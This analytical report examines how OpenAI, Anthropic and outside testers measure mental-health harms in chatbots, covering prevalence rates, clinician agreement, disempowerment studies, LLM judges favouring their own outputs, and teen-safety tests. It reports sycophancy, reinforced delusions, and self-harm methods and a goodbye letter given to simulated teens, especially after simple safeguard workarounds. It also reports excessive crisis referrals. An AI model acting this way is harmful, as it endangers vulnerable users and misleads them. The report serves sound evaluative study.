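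The automated tests exaggerate the gap between models if the test conversations come from the older model's failures. OpenAI says in its system card addendum that it built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. If two equally good models each failed on a different 100 of 1,000 prompts, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made up of the first model's failures. Such a test helps engineers fix known problems, but the jump from 27% to 92% is a poor measure of how much safer ChatGPT became for a typical user in distress.

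On 12 November 2025, sixteen days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave different scores for the same two models on tests with the same names.

| Test | Model | Published 27 October | Published 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | August | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| | October | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | August | 0.507 | 0.688 |
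| | October | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm intent | August | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| | October | 0.933 | 0.893 |

The August model's reported failure rate on emotional reliance dropped from 49% to 31% between the two publications, but in both, the October model had about 95% fewer failures. On self-harm intent, the October model made about half as many errors as its predecessor in the first set of results but exactly as many in the second. It still did better on a separate test about self-harm instructions. OpenAI did not explain why the two sets of results differed. The cause could be changes to the tests or graders, or chance.

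The November scores also differed widely between models. GPT-5 Thinking, a version that works through a problem before replying, scored 0.466 on mental health, about half the score of the updated default model that the October publication covered.

### How far clinicians agree

More than 170 clinicians helped with the October work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 replies as desirable or undesirable. OpenAI reported that they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so two experts rating the same reply would disagree about a quarter of the time.

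This level of agreement is less impressive than it may sound, because raters who guess will also agree fairly often. If two raters each approve half of the replies at random, they will agree 50% of the time. If they each approve 80%, they will agree 68% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies rated good, so the clinicians may have done much better than chance or only slightly better. The company called their reliability "fair".

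Suppose every reply is either good or bad, and each clinician judges it correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two clinicians would then agree in 74.5% of cases, close to the middle of OpenAI's range. A perfect automated grader, checked against one clinician's labels, would appear only 85% accurate. A developer who tuned the grader to match that clinician more closely would be training it to repeat the clinician's mistakes.

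Disagreement of this kind also makes improvements look smaller. If a model's rate of bad replies fell from 50% to 10%, these clinicians would report a fall from 50% to 22%, because they would wrongly reject 15% of the good replies. An 80% reduction would look like a 56% reduction. This could explain part of the gap between the clinicians' ratings and the automated scores, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

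If clinicians' mistakes are random, a company can reduce their effect by asking more clinicians. A majority vote of three such clinicians would be right about 94% of the time. But some disagreements probably reflect different beliefs about good care, such as how soon to mention a hotline or how firmly to challenge a delusion. More raters won't settle those disagreements, so OpenAI chooses which view goes into its taxonomy. An automated score of 92% then means that the model usually follows that view, which a sizeable minority of experts may reject.

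The agreement figures cover only the model's replies. OpenAI didn't publish figures for how often experts agree that a user is suicidal or psychotic, although its prevalence estimates depend on such judgements. Agreement across all users would surely be much higher, because most conversations are about subjects such as cooking or computer code and are easy to rule out. Borderline conversations are harder to judge. If there are two borderline cases for every clear one, a lenient reviewer who counts both kinds could report a rate three times that of a strict reviewer who counts only the clear cases.

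### What the critics asked for

A week after OpenAI published its figures, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, objected in a brief for Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. OpenAI did give some reasons for the categories it included. It said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and that its suicide work already covered the most acute form of depression. These reasons do not explain why it left out addiction or eating disorders. OpenAI later added tests on eating disorders for users under 18, so it evidently came to think the subject worth measuring.

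Nguyen, Meyer and Levine also complained that OpenAI had not described in detail how it found the conversations. A company might reasonably worry that publishing its exact method would teach some users to avoid detection, and that releasing the conversations would expose people at their most vulnerable. OpenAI could still have published its full definitions, its sample size and its detector's error rates without revealing anyone's messages, and these would have answered much of the criticism.

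OpenAI may now be collecting some of the evidence it would need. *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (May 2026), the company's Japanese announcement of its "trusted contact" feature, says ChatGPT may notify a person the user has chosen if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. If the reviewers record which automated flags they reject, OpenAI can calculate the precision of those flags. To estimate sensitivity, reviewers would also have to read unflagged conversations, and they may have little time for that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

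The Georgetown brief also questions how independent the clinicians are, and whether their advice would prevail if it threatened revenue. OpenAI's publication doesn't settle this, but it shows that the clinicians did more than review finished work, as the brief suspected, because some of them wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts. This makes the ratings less independent, since members of the same network helped to define a good answer and to judge the results. Still, their ratings were less favorable to OpenAI than most of its automated scores, and the company published them.

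Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, pointed out in a New York Times essay, republished as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that the new statistics included no earlier rates, so readers could not tell whether the problems had become less common. Two weeks before the figures came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler called for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

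OpenAI may not have had any earlier rates of user distress, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that it was not yet looking for distress in the spring of 2025. But it must have had some earlier data on its models' replies to estimate that bad replies in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80% since August. Publishing the August and October levels would have partly answered Adler.

OpenAI warned against comparing its later figures with these because of changes in method, and regular reports would have to deal with such changes. A lower figure for suicidal users next year might mean that fewer users were suicidal or that the definition had become narrower. Keeping the same taxonomy would avoid this problem but would also preserve the taxonomy's mistakes.

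Statisticians often handle such changes by running the old and new methods side by side for a while. If the old method gave 0.15% and the new one gave 0.20% for the same week, readers would know that the extra 0.05 percentage points came from the change in method. Fixed publication dates would also stop a company from waiting for good news before publishing.

### What OpenAI has published since

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have updated its three rates for users as a whole, though Newton had hoped for new data within six months to a year. ChatGPT's audience had meanwhile grown to more than a billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed explicit suicidal intent, that would be more than 1.5 million people, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has changed.

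OpenAI has instead published more about how its models behave. Its November 2025 system card described early results from A/B tests, which give different models to different groups of real users. OpenAI reported whether bad replies seemed to become more or less common, but gave no rates. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult mental health test but slightly better with real users. OpenAI had low confidence in the real-user result because bad replies are rare and the A/B tests were small, which made the margins of error wide.

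OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimates the prevalence of unsafe replies, not of users in distress. The company took recent conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would count as potential harassment before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI called the method experimental and acknowledged that it sometimes produces significant biases. When the company had the older model rewrite its own replies, the estimated rates did not match those from its real conversations.

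OpenAI's other publications on mental health reported new features or test results. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised tests that simulate long conversations with people in distress, but gave no new rates. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the earlier rate, so the increase could have been from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

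OpenAI has also become more explicit about the limits of comparing its results over time. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) advises readers not to compare its scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and datasets keep changing. It recommends using the scores that OpenAI recalculates for a few older models in each new card. OpenAI therefore chooses which models are compared as well as how they are tested.

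The same card reported a statistically significant decline in the model's performance on self-harm in conversations with simulated users. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that bad replies had not increased in a trial with real users and that it would investigate the discrepancy. It did not publish the rates from that trial, so readers cannot tell whether the trial was large enough to detect a rise.

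OpenAI already has a place for regular safety figures. Its *Deployment safety* page directs readers to transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety. In October 2026, the company also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). A table of the three October 2025 rates, measured again under both the original and current definitions, would fit alongside these reports.

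## Anthropic's use of Claude to classify conversations with Claude

Anthropic also publishes studies of how people use its chatbot, Claude, and what can go wrong, and it uses Claude models as the detectors. For some of these studies, it has released the detector's prompts and small tests of how often the detector agrees with people, which make it much easier to see how Anthropic's choices affect its results. OpenAI published neither for its October 2025 rates.

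### Clio

Anthropic's first tool for this work was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone having to read them. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, stating, for example, the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude gives each group a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts, who can browse the groups but don't see the conversations.

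Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a tiny group could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A language model then grades each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that reveal too much. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

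Anthropic also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is accurate enough to show that coding is a more common use than travel planning, but a 6% error rate is too high to reliably measure a harm that affects one conversation in a thousand. Real conversations are also messier than artificial ones and often cover several topics.

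Clio doesn't need a harm taxonomy, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to list. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But the minimum group size makes rare problems hard to see. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a run on 100,000 conversations will include about ten cases. With a minimum of 50, those cases can't form their own group, and the description of the larger group they end up in may not mention them. A run on a million conversations would include about 100 cases, which could be enough to form a group.

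### Counting emotional conversations

Anthropic has since combined Clio with detectors for predefined categories. In June 2025, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* reported that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that people were talking to Claude personally because of an emotional or psychological need. The company used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to look for counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay in about 4.5 million conversations.

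According to the study's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, and agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84% of the time. This sample is too small to estimate how often the detector wrongly counted ordinary conversations. If it wrongly counted 1% of them, about a third of the 2.9% of conversations it counted would be mistakes.

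The categories also left out some emotional conversations. When Anthropic separately asked Claude which conversations were emotionally significant to the user, 14% of those it picked fell outside every category. Many were about medical information, dreams or poetry, which the company had excluded on purpose. Including the whole 14% would raise the rate to 3.4% at most.

A more worrying gap was whether the conversations harmed people. Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three, and found that people usually ended slightly more positive. It took this as a sign that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns, but acknowledged that it had measured people's language and not their wellbeing. The appendix shows that Anthropic instructed the model rating the messages to ignore what people were talking about. The prompt includes the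 example of someone who feels peace when thinking about death, which the model was to rate as positive. A suicidal person who became calmer after deciding to die could therefore count as an improvement. The study also left out delusions, although Anthropic said they needed separate research.

### Why 2.9% and 1.9% are hard to compare

OpenAI's figure for a similar use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to classify a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and presents this as evidence that AI isn't becoming people's therapist. At 2.5 billion messages a day, though, 1.9% is almost 48 million messages.

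Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for emotional support aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. Anthropic's percentage is about one and a half times OpenAI's, but the share of ChatGPT conversations that are about relationships depends on how many messages they contain. That share would be about 1% if they have twice as many messages as other conversations, and about 3.7%, more than Anthropic's figure, if they have half as many.

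The two companies also drew their categories differently. Anthropic counted coaching and advice on dealing with other people, so a question about handling a difficult colleague could qualify. OpenAI has a separate category for practical guidance, which may include many such questions. Each company has published broader figures. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts "Expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play, at 11% of usage. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that, in a sample with one conversation per user, about 6% of users asked what to do in their personal lives, including questions about jobs, health and money.

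| Company | What it counted | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% | Conversations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same, plus counselling, coaching and interpersonal advice | 2.9% | Conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% | Conversations, one per user |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Messages |
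| OpenAI, 2025 | The same, plus games and role-play | 2.3% | Messages |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Expressing" | 11% | Messages |

Someone could cite a figure below 0.5% to show that emotional use is rare, or 11% to show that it is common. Anthropic's figure rose from 2.9% to 6%, but the later study counted questions about debt and immigration, so the increase doesn't show that people became twice as likely to confide in Claude. Emotional use may still differ between Claude and ChatGPT, since they attract different users. OpenAI could find out by running Anthropic's published prompts on ChatGPT conversations.

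None of these figures measures harm, since most people who ask a chatbot about a relationship are presumably fine. They also aren't comparable with OpenAI's later rates for suicidal intent, which count users rather than conversations.

### The disempowerment study

Anthropic's most detailed study of harm so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), examined conversations in which Claude might weaken people's grip on reality or their control over their own lives. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

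A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for harm. It defined three kinds, and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- **Reality distortion potential.** Claude could give the user a false picture of the world. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong. Occasionally asking for its opinion is mild, while trusting only Claude's ethical guidance is severe.
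- **Action distortion potential.** The user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. Asking whether to send a text now is mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe.

The team also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

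The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these using detailed written rules. If it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude wrote.

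Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives one in 6,000 for action distortion. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues didn't report a combined rate for moderate and severe cases, but they did report how many of these cases they used to study patterns of behaviour. Dividing those numbers by the full sample size gives the approximate rates in the third column.

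| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.53% | None found |
| Action | About 0.017% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

### Which choices move the rates

The reported rates depend heavily on which severity levels are counted. Including moderate cases makes reality distortion about six times as common and action distortion about fifty times as common. Action distortion then overtakes reality distortion, which is the most common problem among severe cases. Anthropic's summary that severe potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations is accurate, but a critic could use the same data to say that nearly one in a hundred conversations involve handing Claude a significant personal decision. The study counted conversations rather than people,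 so neither figure is the share of users affected.

Rates are higher when they measure potential rather than confirmed harm. For moderate and severe cases combined, potential reality distortion was ten times as common as confirmed cases, and potential action distortion was almost fifty times as common. Plenty of people who ask Claude to write a difficult message are probably happy with the result. But someone who regrets sending it may never return to tell Claude, and someone with a delusion may not realise that anything is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues treat their confirmed rates as likely lower bounds. The true rate of harm could be between the two figures, or higher than both if the detector missed many cases.

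Several other choices lower the rates. The team excluded conversations in which users were knowingly roleplaying. It also excluded those in which users showed malicious intent, reasoning that Claude shouldn't empower those users anyway. It examined each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who asked Claude to make one small decision in each of fifty chats. Its rules also don't count agreement with a user's existing moral views as value judgement distortion. If someone repeatedly complains that a colleague is a bad person and Claude keeps saying that their concerns are valid, the correct rating is "none".

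Here too, the rate depends on which conversations are counted. Software development made up around 40% of conversations but carried little risk. If it contained no severe cases, leaving it out would raise the rate of severe reality distortion potential from 0.076% to about 0.13%. The risk is concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses Claude to discuss their marriage.

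### How well the detector matched people

One person checked the detector by rating 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched slightly more of them exactly (76%), but more often differed by two levels or more.

The 96% figure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match because they are one level apart, but the study's main results depend on separating them. The sample contained roughly 1,100 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 6,000 with moderate potential. If one in ten of those moderate cases should have been rated severe, the severe rate would be about 0.12% instead of 0.076%, and all of those errors would still count as matches.

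The test also can't show how often the detector flags harmless conversations, because the team deliberately included more high-severity examples than occur in normal use. That was a sensible way to test whether the detector recognises severe cases, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. The test used only one rater, so it can't measure whether people agree with each other.

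Sharma and colleagues tested the initial filter on a larger sample of 5,000 conversations. It removed about 12% of those that the full detector would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion, though it seemed to miss fewer of the severe cases. If the filter did the same in the main study, correcting for the missed conversations would raise the rates by about 13%.

The team found another error by studying groups of flagged conversations. The detector had flagged some conversations for treating Claude as an authority when users were actually demanding that Claude call *them* "Master". The team disclosed this error and warned readers not to treat any of its rates as precise. The narrow margins of error around the published rates cover only sampling error, so they exclude misclassifications like this one.

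### Bad news that Anthropic published

Several of the study's findings make Anthropic look bad. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The study used the same detector and rules throughout, so a change of method can't explain the rise.

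The cause is still unclear. High-risk subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have left a thumbs down for failed tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations. The increase was gradual, so the new models were probably not the only cause.

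Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This was also true when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but they gave a thumbs up less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. These results support the concern that people may sound happier as a chatbot draws them deeper into a delusion. They also cast doubt on the 2025 study's treatment of a more positive tone as reassuring.

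The team then checked whether Anthropic's training methods would discourage the problem. It tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training and which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The test used 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

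A company that wanted only to look good would have had little reason to publish these results, and the paper didn't offer a fix. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude had been sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree or praise, in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This time it also reported an improvement. On relationship guidance, the new Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test built from real conversations where earlier models had failed. As with OpenAI's tests, selecting conversations this way can exaggerate progress.

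These publications suggest that Anthropic doesn't hide everything unflattering, but they can't show whether it measured other harms and kept the results private.

### Whether Claude goes easy on Claude

Researchers have worried for several years that language models show "self-preference" when they grade answers, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. In a typical experiment, a model sees two answers to the same question, one of which it wrote, and picks the better one.

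*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may usually pick its own answer because that answer is better, not because the model is biased. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality to identify bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of three outside models, and found that a judge's bias depends partly on the style of the answers and on the data used in the judge's later training.

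Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't enough, because a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging other answers to it. They looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. If a judge votes for its own bad answer 40% of the time and for the other model's bad answer 36% of the time, only the difference of four percentage points is self-preference, and the rest is poor judgement.

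The team repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias varied a lot. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points, while GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than those of other models. Larger models tended to show more bias. For subjective tasks, the team used other language models to judge which answer was better, so those results are less certain. The main results don't cover Claude.

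These experiments involve choosing between two answers. Anthropic's detector reads one conversation and compares it with written rules, so it has no rival answer to reject. Many of its ratings, such as those for vulnerability, are mainly about the user, so favouritism towards Claude would have little effect on them. Favouritism could matter more for reality distortion, where the detector decides whether Claude said something wrong. Even there, Claude Opus 4.5 seldom judged its own words, because it handled only about 13% of conversations in the period. Other Claude models handled the rest, and Roytburg and colleagues didn't test whether a model favours closely related ones.

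Sheahan and Carroll's comparison may be the most relevant evidence so far. In it, an OpenAI judge and an Anthropic tool ranked models almost identically, but a bias too small to change the ranking could still affect a published rate.

Poor judgement may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If Claude encourages a delusion because it doesn't recognise it as one, a similar Claude model may miss the same delusion when it acts as the detector. Roytburg and colleagues reasonably separated poor judgement from self-preference, since they wanted to know whether models favour themselves. The distinction hardly matters for a harm rate, because the detector would miss cases for either reason, and it would be most likely to miss the ones that Claude handled worst.

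The prompts in Anthropic's 2025 appendix identified the chatbot as Claude, which could also affect the detector's results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labeling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict. Anthropic could test for this by running the same prompts with a different name.

To test whether Claude shares blind spots with the Claude models it checks, Anthropic could ask several people to label a few thousand conversations that users had agreed to share, then compare how many harmful replies Claude and another company's model each missed. Sharma and colleagues compared their human rater only with two Claude models. They published their prompts so that others could compare chatbots from different companies, and researchers could also use those prompts to compare detectors.

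## What outsiders found by testing ChatGPT and collecting chats

People outside OpenAI can't read private ChatGPT conversations, so they look for harm in other ways. Some open accounts and pretend to be users in distress. Others ask people for copies of their real chats, or count the incidents that reach the news. Outsiders can choose their own harm categories, but only OpenAI has a representative sample of conversations.

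### Two accounts of ChatGPT's teenage users

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it identifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to "measure and publish what we are learning". It released its first figures on 7 October in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. According to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that less than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

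On the same day, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the launch and half after. The testers received no parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, and found that ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that clinicians thought necessary.

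OpenAI's usage figures can be accurate even if a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily. If 1.9% of teenagers used it for four hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes a day, and the heavy users would account for almost a third of the total time.

OpenAI can also count only the teenagers it has identified. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. They also gave their age as 13, but OpenAI's age-estimation system never moved the accounts to the teen version. Teenagers who sign up as adults may therefore be missing from OpenAI's averages, and they may use ChatGPT differently from those who give their real age.

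The figure for break reminders is hard to interpret without a comparison group. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that the reminders are meant to appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Many teenagers may be about to stop by then anyway. If those still using ChatGPT at that point would stay another eight minutes on average, and were equally likely to leave at any moment, 46% would leave within five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random half of eligible conversations.

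The reminders may also miss many long sessions. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. OpenAI's "nearly half" figure leaves out any teenager who used ChatGPT for hours this way and never saw a reminder.

### Why the parental alerts didn't arrive

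Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious danger. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media linked each of its new accounts to a parent account. Its testers then played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. In Common Sense Media's earlier tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

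After the tests, OpenAI told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and it added this to a help page. A spokesperson told Reuters that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI said it uses this time to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It said it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked.

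Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours. It stood by its conclusion because the accounts linked for longer hadn't produced alerts either. But it didn't publish how many of those there were, and a small number would be weak evidence. With 13 of them, a system that caught 20% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of sending no alerts. With only five, a system that caught 45% would have the same chance. Either rate would be poor for a safety feature, so the result is worrying even on a generous reading.

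The testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single disclosure is.

However, the older accounts had also been linked for much longer, so the linking delay could explain much of the same pattern. They were also paid accounts, while the new ones were free. Only the new accounts that had passed the three-hour mark can help separate the effect of account history from that of the delay. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day or two, and then run the same conversations.

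Tech Times UK's headline figure was two alerts in 450 prompts. The prompts covered many conditions, and the parent account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. No parent needs an alert for every message, and counting by subject gives a much better result than the headline figure, which makes the system look almost useless. However, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more as the testers continued to write about the same dangers.

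### What counts as a missed referral

Common Sense Media's other main finding came from 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts before and after the launch from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and recorded what each reply recommended. The last column of the table shows 100% minus the post-launch result.

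| What the reply had to include | Before launch | After launch | Missed after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 77% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% | 42% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | 63% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% | 26% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 6% |

The institute's "more than one in four" is the 26% in the fourth row. It counts replies as misses if the only help they suggested was a trusted adult. The miss rate would be at most 6% if suggesting a trusted adult were enough, and 77% if only a hotline counted. A clinician could defend any of these rules. Telling a parent may be the most useful thing a teenager can do, but one of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father. Outsiders who define their own categories can change a rate as much as a company can.

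The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to only about six prompts, too few to show that the teen version made ChatGPT worse. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to explain by chance. But the institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. Replies also became about half as long, which left less room to list several kinds of help.

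The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, that share fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that offered any resource stayed at 88%, below the 95% that the institute requires for clear disclosures of a crisis.

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* defends this high threshold by arguing that a single miss can be fatal, so vigilance matters more than precision. But the threshold puts no limit on unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT already offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one. The institute warned that teenagers who see too many referrals may stop reading them.

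Common Sense Media didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, whereas OpenAI published an agreement rate for the clinicians who rated its models in 2025. Raters should rarely disagree about whether a reply names a hotline, but the miss rate also depends on which prompts they think call for one, and they are more likely to disagree about that.

Neither Common Sense Media's figures nor OpenAI's show how often ChatGPT misses a real teenager in crisis. Common Sense Media made up the crises in its tests, so it could measure the share that ChatGPT missed but not how often teenagers send such messages. If one teenager in 1,000 made a similar disclosure each week, a 26% miss rate would mean 260 missed referrals a week for every million teenage users. If one in 10,000 did, there would be 26. OpenAI has the records to estimate both the miss rate and the number of disclosures, but its first report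 on teenagers was about the time they spent and how they studied. Its October 2025 rates for suicidal users didn't separate teenagers from adults.

### A harsher result from a campaign group

On 23 November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published another test of ChatGPT with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reported that the Center judged 41% of the responses harmful. The share doubled to 82% when the testers used simple ways to get around the safeguards. The harmful responses included suggested ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old.

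These percentages, like those from OpenAI's own difficult tests, don't apply to ordinary conversations. Even among teenagers who make requests like the Center's, the rate of harmful responses would depend on how many try a workaround. If one in five did, and the test were otherwise realistic, about 49% of responses would be harmful.

The Center's findings seem to conflict with those of Common Sense Media, whose testers had finished less than two months earlier. Those testers reported that ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and that it failed mainly by not directing teenagers to help. The two groups may have used different prompts, pushed ChatGPT to different degrees, or drawn the line between harmful and acceptable replies in different places. OpenAI could also have changed the model in between. Swapping prompts and having each group grade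 the other's transcripts would help show which explanation is right.

They agreed about parental alerts. The Center found that the alerts failed to arrive in almost all the cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. OpenAI had publicly described the linking delay by then. If the Center's researchers allowed for that delay, their result is stronger evidence against the alerts than the October result from new accounts.

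The Center had run a similar test in 2025. According to Education Week (2025), each fictional teenager had 20 set prompts, and the researchers judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. Repeating the same prompts shows how consistently ChatGPT gives harmful answers to them, but not how it would handle a wider range of questions, however many responses are collected.

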